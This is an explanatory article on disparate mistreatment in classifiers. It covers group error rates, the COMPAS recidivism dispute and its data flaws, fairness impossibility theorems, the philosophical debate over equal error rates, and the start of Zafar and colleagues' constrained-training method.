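# Disparate mistreatment: training classifiers to have equal error rates across groups without using the protected attribute in decisions

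## Classifiers, group error rates and the uses of a protected attribute

Disparate mistreatment is a difference between social groups in how often an automated decision rule makes mistakes about their members. A bank's software might reject creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, or a court's risk tool might label harmless black defendants dangerous more often than harmless white ones. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term and proposed a way to reduce the difference during training, so that the finished rule needs no information about anyone's sex or race. The characteristic that defines the groups being compared is called the protected attribute, or in many papers the "sensitive attribute". The main alternative approach keeps the trained model unchanged and then sets a separate cut-off for each group.

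### From a person to a yes or no

Suppose a judge has to decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and the county has software that predicts whether the defendant will reoffend within two years. The software receives a list of features, written $x$: age, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge. It has to predict the true label $y$, which is positive if the defendant reoffends in that time and negative if not. Nobody knows $y$ on the day of the hearing, but the county has old cases whose outcomes are now known, and these serve as training data.

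The "positive" class can be either the good or the bad outcome. In the bail case it is the bad outcome. In a lending model it may mean "will repay", and then a false negative is an applicant who would have repaid but is refused a loan. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, call this reversal a frequent source of confusion.

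Most classifiers first compute a score, ideally the probability $p$ that the label is positive given the features, and then use a threshold to turn the score into a decision. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose flagging a harmless person does harm $a$ and missing a future offender does harm $b$. The expected harm is $(1-p)a$ from flagging someone and $pb$ from not flagging them, so flagging is better when $p > a/(a+b)$. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 1/2, which also gives the fewest mistakes overall. If flagging a harmless person is three times as bad as missing a future offender, the threshold rises to 3/4. A rule that applies the right threshold to the true probabilities is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other rule with the same inputs has lower expected harm.

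Nobody has the true probabilities either, so a model has to approximate them. Logistic regression, the model in all of Zafar and colleagues' experiments, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get $\theta^T x$, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Fitting the model means choosing the weights $\theta$ that minimize a loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the labels. For logistic regression the loss is $-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$, which is convex (bowl-shaped), so a computer can reliably find its minimum. The cases that score exactly 1/2 satisfy $\theta^T x = 0$ and form the decision boundary, a flat surface in the space of features that separates the predicted positives from the predicted negatives.

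The loss is a sum over everybody in the training data, and it contains no term for how the mistakes fall across groups.

### Counting errors by group

The standard real example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) treated scores of 5 and above as predictions that the person would reoffend, and compared the predictions with what happened over two years.

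| Group and outcome | Scored low risk | Scored higher risk | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | False positive rate 44.8% |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | False negative rate 28.0% |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | False positive rate 23.5% |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 | False negative rate 47.7% |

The false positive rate is the share of people whose true label is negative that the classifier marks positive, which for the black defendants in the table is 805 out of 990 + 805. The false negative rate is the share of people whose true label is positive that it marks negative, here 532 out of 532 + 1,369. Both rates divide by the number of people with a given true label, not the number who received a given prediction. The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive, 51 percent for the black defendants and 39 percent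 for the white ones.

Almost none of this is visible in overall accuracy. The scores were right for 64 percent of black defendants and 67 percent of white defendants, but the mistakes were mostly false alarms for black defendants and mostly misses for white defendants.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff. Each threshold gives one point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative rate, on the vertical axis. A threshold so low that everyone is classified as positive gives the top right corner, and one so high that nobody is gives the bottom left. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so an area of 1/2 is no better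 than guessing and an area of 1 means the scores separate the two classes perfectly.

Each group has its own curve, and a shared threshold can put the groups at different points. In the COMPAS table, black defendants are at (0.45, 0.72) and white defendants at (0.23, 0.52). The tool ranks defendants about equally well in both groups, so ranking accuracy does not explain the gap. ProPublica computed a concordance score, a close relative of the area under the curve, and got 62.3 percent for black defendants and 62.5 percent for white defendants. A stricter common cut-off did not help either. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely labelled high risk.

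### Unequal errors without intent

In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,000 people each, and the only feature is whether a person has many or few prior offences. In both groups, 60 percent of people with many priors reoffend, compared with 30 percent of people with few. The most accurate rule flags everyone with many priors. The groups differ only in how many people have many priors.

| | Group A | Group B |
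|---|---|---|
| Many priors, flagged | 600 (360 reoffend) | 300 (180 reoffend) |
| Few priors, not flagged | 400 (120 reoffend) | 700 (210 reoffend) |
| Base rate | 48% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 240 of 520, or 46% | 120 of 610, or 20% |
| False negative rate | 120 of 480, or 25% | 210 of 390, or 54% |

Group A's false positive rate is more than twice group B's, although the rule treats any two people with the same record identically. The rule is also Bayes-optimal, and adding group membership as an input would not change any decisions, because membership adds no information once you know a person's priors. More generally, predictors that minimize expected loss usually have different error rates in different groups, which is the starting point of *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023). Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan link this to differing base rates in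 particular.

Unequal error rates can also come from problems with the data. A company that has mostly hired from one group has more training data on that group, so its model may be more accurate for that group. The features may also be less informative about one group than about another. In such cases one group can have higher rates of both false positives and false negatives, and better data might help, whereas more records of the same kind would not change the error rates in the invented example.

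Deleting the protected attribute may not remove differences in how a model treats groups. Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text, calls this remedy the folk theory of fair machine learning and uses ZIP codes as a counterexample. If ZIP code correlates with both race and the outcome, a model with no race column can still give the races different predictions. The invented example is an even clearer case, because its rule had no group column to delete.

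Deleting the protected attribute may not remove the information it carries when there are many other features. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that features that each correlate only slightly with the attribute can together identify it. Suppose the features are independent and each follows a bell curve in both groups, with the two means a fifth of a standard deviation apart. If the groups are equal in size, the best guess of membership from $n$ features is right with probability $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 54 percent with one feature, 84 percent with a hundred, and about 98 percent with four hundred. A model trained on such data can infer the deleted attribute, and the resulting classifier is essentially the same as before the deletion.

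### Where the attribute enters

So removing an error gap takes an active step, and that step needs data on who belongs to which group. The data can come in at three points, and the timing matters a great deal.

One use of the protected attribute is in fitting the model. Zafar and colleagues add a fairness constraint that the weights must satisfy as training minimizes the loss. The constraint compares mistakes across groups, so every training record has to include the protected attribute. However, they keep the attribute out of the features $x$, and the finished classifier is group-blind because it takes only $x$. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, use the term "disparate learning processes" for methods that use the attribute in training but produce a group-blind classifier.

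The protected attribute can also be used in the decision itself. A group-aware classifier takes it as an input for each new person. Setting a separate threshold for each group also requires the attribute, because somebody must look up the person's group before choosing the threshold. Post-hoc adjustment usually relies on such thresholds. It changes how a trained model's scores become decisions without retraining the model.

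Auditing a classifier for unequal error rates also requires the protected attribute, because nobody can compute a false positive rate for women without knowing which people in the records are women. ProPublica could fill in the table above only because the sheriff's office had recorded each defendant's race.

In this literature, "without using the protected attribute" means without using it in decisions. A lender that has never collected its customers' race cannot use its existing records to apply Zafar and colleagues' constraint or to check whether error rates are equal across racial groups.

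Whether to impose fairness during or after training is a separate choice from whether the final rule uses the protected attribute, though people often confuse the two. Zafar and colleagues tested a version of their method that constrains training but keeps the attribute as a feature, so the final rule is group-aware. They used this version in their experiment on the COMPAS data, where race was a feature and, according to a footnote, every method compared had access to it when making decisions.

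### The COMPAS dispute and its data

In 2016 the American investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS gave a higher-risk label to black defendants who did not reoffend nearly twice as often as to white defendants who did not. White defendants who did reoffend were more often mislabelled as lower-risk. Northpointe (now Equivant), the company behind COMPAS, defended the scores by a different measure, the share of predictions that turn out wrong. The higher-risk label was wrong for fairly similar shares of the two groups, 37 percent of the black defendants who received it and 41 percent of the white defendants. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, credits the dispute with prompting much of the research on definitions of algorithmic fairness, including proofs that some popular fairness goals cannot all hold at once.

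ProPublica also released its data, which is largely why the case has lasted. It had used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. The error table above comes from a file of 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. Zafar and colleagues used a smaller version with 5,278 people, in which 52 percent of the 3,175 black defendants and 39 percent of the 2,103 white defendants reoffended. The researchers trained new classifiers on this data rather than studying the COMPAS scores. The classifiers predicted reoffending from age band, gender, race, number of priors and whether the charge was a felony.

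ProPublica made a mistake in the two-year file that inflates the reoffending rate. It stopped collecting criminal records at the end of March 2016, so nobody screened after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. Barenstein plotted the defendants by screening date and found that, among those screened too late, ProPublica had dropped the ones who did not reoffend but kept the 998 who did. Without those 998, the share who reoffend falls from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. Barenstein reports that it falls from 51 to 43 percent for black defendants and from 39 to 30 percent for white defendants.

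ProPublica's headline finding still holds despite the surplus reoffenders. The false positive rate does not change, because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend. The false negative rate hardly changes, because the surplus reoffenders had much the same scores as the others. The surplus is a bigger problem for anyone training a new classifier on the file, since the model will learn from a base rate that is about nine percentage points too high. The base rates in Zafar and colleagues' version are close to the uncorrected ones, which suggests that it has the same surplus.

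Other defects have no simple correction. ProPublica found that 3.75 percent of a random sample of 400 cases had a score matched to the wrong criminal record. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) add in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that the file covers a single county, does not clearly record whether a defendant was in jail or free before trial, and, according to Northpointe, lacks several of the risk factors that COMPAS uses.

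The most serious defect is in the label. "Reoffended" in these data means that police made a new arrest, and arrests depend on where police patrol and whom they stop. If those practices differ by race, a classifier can have equal error rates on the recorded labels and unequal ones on actual offending, as Fabris and colleagues point out. Features such as prior arrests have the same weakness. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) quotes a former New Orleans public defender as saying that three past arrests suggested little more about a black man there than that he had been living in the city, but suggested something really bad about a white man. The invented example above assumed that priors mean the same in both groups, which may well be false in real arrest data.

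Bao and colleagues advise researchers not to use COMPAS as a generic test of new fairness methods, and suggest well-designed simulations for papers that do not need criminal justice data. COMPAS was already widely used by then. Fabris and colleagues surveyed 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and found that it appeared in 81 of them, more than any other dataset except a census dataset on income. It is still used, for example as a real-world case study in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025).

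## What disparate mistreatment means and whether it measures unfairness

A classifier's error rates for two groups can be nearly equal by one measure and very different by another. Zafar and colleagues list five error rates and define disparate mistreatment as a difference between groups in whichever rate is chosen. All five can be calculated from ProPublica's counts for COMPAS.

| Error rate | Mistakes as a share of | Black defendants | White defendants |
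|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misclassification | everyone | 36% | 33% |
| False positive | people who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| False negative | people who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| False discovery | people scored higher risk | 37% | 41% |
| False omission | people scored low risk | 35% | 29% |

The 2017 method can constrain the first three error rates. Zafar and colleagues leave false discovery and false omission rates to future work because they are computationally harder to constrain. Those two rates divide by the number of people the classifier flags or clears, which changes as training changes the weights, while the number of people who reoffended stays fixed.

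The choice of which error rate to equalize depends on which mistake does the harm. For pretrial decisions, Zafar and colleagues suggest the false positive rate, since jailing a harmless person may be worse than releasing a dangerous one. For loans, they suggest the false negative rate, because the harm falls on creditworthy applicants whom the bank turns away. Where a positive prediction leads to expensive medical treatment, the false discovery rate may matter more. Their first example of disparate mistreatment also concerns false discovery, although their method does not handle differences in that rate. In this example, New York's stop-and-frisk programme would show disparate mistreatment if stops turned up weapons at different rates for different races.

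At about the same time, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a condition called equalized odds. It requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true label. With $\hat y$ for the prediction and $z$ for the attribute, this means

$$P(\hat y = 1 \mid z=0,\, y) = P(\hat y = 1 \mid z=1,\, y) \quad \text{for } y = 1 \text{ and for } y = -1.$$

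This probability is the false positive rate for people whose true label is negative, and one minus the false negative rate for people whose true label is positive. So equalized odds holds exactly when there is no disparate mistreatment in either rate. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only equal false negative rates. They intend it for cases where the positive label is the good one, such as repaying a loan.

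Equalized odds does not guarantee equal overall error rates. If $\pi$ is a group's base rate, its overall error rate is $\pi \cdot \text{FNR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}$, where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. Two groups with the same FNR and FPR but different base rates will therefore have different overall error rates, unless FNR and FPR are equal. As a result, even the three rates that the 2017 method handles usually cannot all be equal across groups.

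### Six pedestrians

The name "disparate mistreatment" is modeled on two older terms from anti-discrimination law, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Zafar and colleagues use those terms for conditions on probabilities, which capture only part of what a court would consider. A classifier avoids disparate treatment if $P(\hat y \mid x, z) = P(\hat y \mid x)$, meaning that a person's group makes no difference to the prediction once the other features are known. Every group-blind classifier meets this condition. A classifier avoids disparate impact if $P(\hat y = 1 \mid z=0) = P(\hat y = 1 \mid z=1)$, meaning that it gives positive decisions to equal shares of both groups. This is also called statistical parity or demographic parity. This condition doesn't depend on the true label, so even a perfect classifier fails it when base rates differ.

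Zafar and colleagues illustrate all three with a made-up case. Police must decide which of six pedestrians to stop on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. They can see whether each pedestrian has a suspicious bulge in their clothing and whether each is close to a crime scene.

| Pedestrian | Bulge | Near crime scene | Armed | $C_1$ | $C_2$ | $C_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | stop | stop |
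| Man 2 | yes | no | yes | stop | stop | – |
| Man 3 | no | yes | no | stop | – | stop |
| Woman 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | – | stop |
| Woman 2 | yes | no | no | stop | stop | stop |
| Woman 3 | no | no | yes | – | stop | – |

Classifier $C_1$ treats people with the same signs alike, so it has no disparate treatment. But it stops all the men and only two of the three women, and it misses an armed woman but no armed men. $C_2$ stops two people of each sex, which removes the disparate impact. However, it stops man 1 and not woman 1, who shows the same signs, and all its mistakes are about women. $C_3$ has equal error rates for men and women, but it treats man 2 and woman 2, who show the same signs, differently. It is also right about only two of the six people, fewer than either of the other classifiers, so error rates can be equal and still be high.

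Each of the six people has a different combination of sex and signs, so a group-aware rule can classify all of them correctly. That rule stops men who have a bulge, and women who show both signs or neither, which would be absurd in real policing.

No group-blind rule can match it. Man 2 and woman 2 have the same features apart from sex, but only the man is armed, so a group-blind rule must be wrong about one of them. It can get at most five of the six decisions right, and its error rates will differ by sex whichever mistake it makes. Stopping both gives women a false positive rate of 100 percent and men a rate of zero. Stopping neither gives men a false negative rate of 50 percent and women a rate of zero.

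Equalizing both rates without using sex costs one more correct decision. The only unarmed man is near the crime scene without a bulge, and the only unarmed woman has a bulge without being near the scene. Equal false positive rates therefore require the same decision for those two combinations. By the same reasoning, equal false negative rates require the same decision for people with only a bulge and people with neither sign. So everyone except those who show both signs must get the same decision. The rule "stop only if both signs are present" meets this requirement and gets four of the six right. (Stopping everybody also gets four right with equal error rates.)

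| Rule | Correct | False positive rate, men / women | False negative rate, men / women | Share stopped, men / women | Same signs, same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ | 3 of 6 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 50% | 100% / 67% | yes |
| $C_2$ | 4 of 6 | 0% / 100% | 0% / 50% | 67% / 67% | no |
| $C_3$ | 2 of 6 | 100% / 100% | 50% / 50% | 67% / 67% | no |
| Best group-aware rule | 6 of 6 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 67% / 67% | no |
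| A best group-blind rule | 5 of 6 | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 67% / 100% | yes |
| Both signs present | 4 of 6 | 0% / 0% | 50% / 50% | 33% / 33% | yes |

The last rule avoids disparate treatment, impact and mistreatment at once, and all five of its error rates are the same for men and women. This is possible because the example has equal base rates, with two of the three men and two of the three women armed.

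### What happens when base rates differ

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and that 50 percent of A and 25 percent of B will reoffend. A classifier catches 60 percent of the future offenders in each group. It could also either make its flags equally reliable in both groups or equalize the false positive rates.

| | Group A | Group B, flags equally reliable | Group B, error rates equal |
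|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reoffend | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Flagged and do not reoffend | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 50 of 750, or 7% | 150 of 750, or 20% |
| Share of flags that are right | 75% | 75% | 50% |

It cannot do both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation:

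$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, or one minus the false discovery rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates $\pi$, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier never raises a false alarm and both rates are zero. The formula also shows how much of the COMPAS gap comes from base rates. If white defendants had the same PPV and FNR as black defendants but kept their own base rate, their false positive rate would be 27 percent, still far below the 45 percent for black defendants. This is why Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right about their own measures.

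In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a related theorem that covers scores as well as yes-or-no decisions. It shows that three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The first is calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.7, 70 percent should turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. The other two, called balance conditions, extend equal error rates to scores: the average score should be the same in both groups among people whose true label is positive, and also among people whose true label is negative.

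To sketch the proof, let $s_+$ and $s_-$ be the average scores of the positives and negatives. Balance makes these averages the same in both groups. Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its base rate $\pi$, so $\pi s_+ + (1-\pi)s_- = \pi$, which rearranges to $(1-\pi)s_- = \pi(1-s_+)$. If $s_-=0$ and $s_+=1$, prediction is perfect. Otherwise $\pi/(1-\pi) = s_-/(1-s_+)$, and since the right side is the same for both groups, so is the base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that satisfying the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

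This proof uses only one consequence of calibration, so a weaker condition might also conflict with equal error rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove this for base rate tracking, which requires differences in groups' average scores to match differences in their base rates. This condition is strictly weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equalized odds in all but trivial cases. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, introduce a different weakening of calibration, called Spanning, which keeps some of calibration's properties and is compatible with equalized odds.

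Equalized odds also conflicts with the absence of disparate impact. A group's share of positive decisions is $\pi\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}$, where $\pi$ is the group's base rate and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If error rates are equal, the groups' shares differ by the gap in base rates times $(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$. This difference is zero only if the base rates match or the classifier does no better than chance. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)Compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate this with 8,000 hypothetical mortgage applicants, of whom 33 percent of the experienced workers and 10 percent of the young ones would repay. In their example, a classifier that meets both conditions selects 30 percent of both good and bad payers in each group, so it does no better than chance. They recommend checking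 base rates before enforcing equal selection rates.

All these results take the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) instead models people who decide whether to comply with a rule, knowing that a classifier will judge them. A person complies if the private cost is at most $r(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$, where positive means compliant and $r$ is the value of a favourable decision. An institution can equalize the error rates and then adjust $r$ for each group until the groups comply equally often. The base rates are then equal, so error rates and PPV can both match across groups.

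The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for different groups. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, compliance costs follow bell curves with the same spread, but one group's average cost is one unit higher. If the classifier has a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 30 percent, a favourable decision must be worth two units more to the higher-cost group. The decision can sometimes be worth the same to both groups, but not when one group faces systematically higher costs. The model suits tax compliance better than medical diagnosis, since incentives cannot change whether someone already has a disease.

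### The case for equal error rates

The case for choosing equal error rates when the conditions conflict is that, once the outcome is known, we can tell which decision each person should have received. People who should have received the same decision are alike in the way that matters, so their group should not affect their chance of a wrong one. Kleinberg and colleagues make this point when they write that people in the higher-scoring group who turn out negative "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

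The gap in false positive rates also leads directly to harm. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a high-risk label brings a longer sentence. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is then the extra time multiplied by the gap. If the label adds a year, the COMPAS gap of 21 percentage points means that black defendants who would not reoffend get sentences averaging 11 weeks longer than those of white defendants who would not reoffend.

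Another argument for requiring equal error rates is that it shifts the burden of inaccurate predictions to the decision-maker, who can improve them. Hardt and colleagues studied about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003 and found that they predicted default less accurately for minority groups than for white people. With one cut-off for everyone, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people who would not default. The lender, unlike the applicants, can make the scores more accurate by collecting better data. But the lender might equalize error rates by making its decisions about white applicants less accurate, since equalized odds allows no group more accurate decisions than the group that is hardest to predict. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend investing in better features and data before adjusting decisions.

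### Labels that record the wrong thing

The argument from hindsight depends on knowing the true label, but the recorded label may be wrong. Using arrest records as labels can hide a real difference in error rates between groups, as Fabris and colleagues pointed out, but it can also show a difference where none exists.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, 400 of whom will offend. A classifier flags 75 percent of the offenders and 20 percent of the others in both groups, so its real error rates are equal. Police arrest 80 percent of the offenders in group A but only 40 percent in group B, regardless of who was flagged, and arrest no innocent people. An auditor who uses arrests as labels will count flagged offenders who weren't arrested as false positives, and group B has more of them. The measured false positive rate is therefore 26 percent for group A (180 of 680) and 36 percent for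 group B (300 of 840). A constraint that closed this gap would flag more people in group A or fewer in group B, which would make the real error rates unequal.

Switching to another label-based criterion does not solve the problem. In this example, 71 percent of flagged people in each group are offenders, but in the arrest records the figures are 57 percent for group A and 29 percent for group B. Biased labels are therefore no reason to prefer calibration to equal error rates, though they may be a reason to compare selection rates, which need no labels and are equal here at 42 percent. Zafar and colleagues recommend disparate impact when labels are unreliable, as in hiring data that record only past managers' judgments, and intend disparate mistreatment for cases with reliable ground truth. Hardt and colleagues similarly call for close scrutiny of the target variable, which any supervised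 learning needs anyway.

Reliable ground truth is rarer than the pedestrian example suggests. Police learn whether someone is armed only after stopping them, so real stop records can't be used to count the armed people police did not stop. Similarly, lenders never see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Even an accurate label may reflect an earlier injustice. The conference paper *Fairness and Machine Fairness* warns that equalized odds can miss unfairness when the protected attribute itself affects people's qualifications. If schools teach one group badly, a university that predicts graduation with equal error rates across groups could still pass on the schools' unfairness.

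### One threshold, unequal error rates

Another objection accepts the labels but rejects comparing error rates, because they depend on true labels that nobody knows when making the decision. Perhaps fairness instead means treating people alike when the evidence about them is alike. Much of this objection comes from Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel. As in the earlier example of prior offences, a single threshold can produce unequal error rates without treating anyone differently, because the rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group. In a talk abstract reproduced in the blog post *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel’s two talks at Columbia next week)*, Goel argues that requiring parity can harm the groups it is meant to protect. For example, lowering a group's false positive rate may mean releasing some of its higher-risk defendants, and their victims may belong to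 the same group.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, uses a grading example to argue that unequal error rates are not necessarily unfair. A teacher grades papers as A or B, and 80 percent of the Bs are deserved in both sections of the course. In section 1, 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A get a B, an error rate of 10 percent. In section 2, 4 of the 10 papers that deserve an A get a B, an error rate of 40 percent. Filbert, who deserved an A in section 2 but got a B, complains that being in that section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long thinks he can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to his section, because the teacher used the same rubric for everyone and the same paper would have got the same grade in the other section.

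Long argues that a fair procedure sets its threshold according to how bad each type of mistake is. If pretrial detention does more harm to black defendants and their communities, that could justify a higher threshold for them. Equalizing false positive rates also changes the thresholds, but it does so because of base rates, regardless of the harms. Long imagines a programme that gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest, where equalizing false positive rates would make it harder for black defendants to get the money.

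This argument applies most directly to methods that set separate thresholds. A group-blind classifier trained under a constraint still gives the same decision to any two people with the same features, but it equalizes error rates by making less use of the evidence. The "both signs" rule, for example, doesn't use what a bulge alone indicates about men.

The objection does not depend on unequal base rates. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examines eleven statistical criteria and argues that at most calibration is necessary for fairness. In a simplified version of Hedden's example, room A has 10 people whose coins land heads with probability 0.9 and 10 whose coins land heads with probability 0.1. In room B the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The base rate is 50 percent in both rooms. The best possible algorithm reads each coin's bias and predicts heads when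 the probability of heads exceeds one half. Its false positive and false negative rates are both 10 percent in room A and 40 percent in room B, but it is hard to see how the algorithm wrongs anyone in room B. Hedden constructs a case in which such an algorithm violates all ten criteria other than calibration, but allows that a violation may still be evidence of unfairness.

Several replies deny that people are enough like coins. A response to Hedden summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that the coin argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use, and that error-rate criteria may even be necessary for some of them. One clear difference is that a coin's bias fully determines its chances, whereas a defendant's score reflects only what someone chose to record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar and Stone (2023)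 consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonable cost to the advantaged one. The coin algorithm passes this test because nothing could improve its predictions for room B. An algorithm that ignored the coins' biases in room B and gave everyone there a score of 0.5 would fail, even though calibration would allow it.

That seems a better test than equal error rates alone, though a table of errors cannot show whether a better model is possible. Grant (2023), also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a related unfairness. A reliable borrower in a poor neighbourhood may have few ways to show their reliability, because the features that predict repayment are rarer there. A high error rate among good borrowers then points to a real disadvantage, even if the lender has used every record it has. Babic and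 Johnson King (2025) focus on whether the decision-maker cares equally about both groups. They treat a difference between the groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that the decision-maker does not. Hellman (2020) also treats this ratio as only a warning sign, because it depends on base rates.

Calibration also has critics. Hu (2025) points out that scores calibrated for black and white people may not be calibrated when the same people are grouped differently, so a score may not "mean the same thing" regardless of a person's group. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that we do not consider an ordinary hiring process unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently. If so, correcting unequal false positive rates remains an option even when it breaks calibration.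 This does not show that equal error rates are required, and *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* suggests that perhaps neither criterion defines fairness.

### Two stories behind the same numbers

Hardt and colleagues describe two situations that seem morally different but produce identical statistics. This is one of the best reasons not to treat their condition as a definition of fairness.

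In the first situation, a lender has two features. One is a stand-in for the protected attribute, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession, and the other, such as financial activity, is related to the attribute only through whether the person will repay. The most accurate score adds the two together and so penalizes people for their ancestry. Dropping the first feature gives a score that satisfies equalized odds and looks fair. In the second situation, the lender has one feature, wealth, which differs between groups and fully determines the chance of repayment. The most accurate score is wealth itself, which violates equalized odds even though it does not seem discriminatory in itself. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender has to adjust the score according to the person's group.

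Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that the error rates are the same whether the score comes from ancestry and financial activity or from wealth alone. The attribute $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the chance of repayment is $1/(1+e^{-2A})$, or 88 percent in the group with $A=+1$ and 12 percent in the group with $A=-1$. In both cases the most accurate score follows a bell curve with mean $A+Y$ and standard deviation 1, where $Y$ is $+1$ for people who repay and $-1$ for those who do not. Approving everyone with a score above zero gives the first group a false positive rate of 50 percent and a false negative rate of 2 percent, and the second group a false positive rate of 2 percent and a false negative rate of 50 percent. Subtracting $A$ from the score makes all four rates 16 percent.

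So no test that uses only the labels, groups and scores can distinguish the two cases. Calibration does not help, because the most accurate score is calibrated in both, even when it relies on ancestry. Hardt and colleagues add that the features are not enough either without assumptions about what they mean or what causes what. They therefore treat a violation of equalized odds as a reason to investigate, but do not consider either a violation or its absence to be proof. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) blames the apparent impossibility of fairness on judging decisions in isolation, and proposes a broader "substantive" approach that also considers the social conditions around them.

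The difference between the two cases also determines what a training constraint can achieve when decisions don't use the attribute. In the first case, a group-blind classifier can satisfy equalized odds by ignoring ancestry, and its overall error rate rises from 8 to 16 percent. In the second, it can use only wealth. People who repay have an average wealth score of 2 in the richer group and 0 in the poorer group, while people who default have averages of 0 and −2. People who repay in the poorer group therefore have the same distribution of wealth as people who default in the richer group, and any group-blind rule must approve both at the same rate. To satisfy equalized odds, the rule must then approve people who repay and people who default at that same rate in both groups, which makes its overall error rate 50 percent.

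## The original method, a covariance constraint during training

The 2017 method looks for the most accurate classifier whose error rates differ between groups by no more than a chosen slack. For the overall misclassification rate, Zafar and colleagues start from this problem:

$$\min_\theta\ L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad -\epsilon \le P(\hat y\neq y\mid z=0)-P(\hat y\neq y\mid z=1)\le\epsilon.$$

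Here $L$ is the convex loss, $z$ is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and $\epsilon$ is the slack. To constrain false positives instead, the method compares the groups only among people with $y=-1$, and to constrain false negatives, only among people with $y=1$. The protected attribute $z$ appears only in the constraint, so the trained classifier makes decisions without it if $x$ leaves it out.

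### Why error rates make a difficult constraint

A computer can reliably minimize a convex loss if the allowed weights form a convex set, meaning the average of any two allowed weight vectors is also allowed. A limit on the error-rate gap usually does not produce such a set. Suppose a classifier uses one feature and flags everyone above a threshold. Each group has two people the classifier should not flag, with feature values of 1 and 4 in group A and 2 and 3 in group B.

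| Threshold | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| 2.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 3.5 | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

With a slack of 10 points, thresholds of 0.5 and 2.5 both satisfy the constraint, but their average, 1.5, does not.
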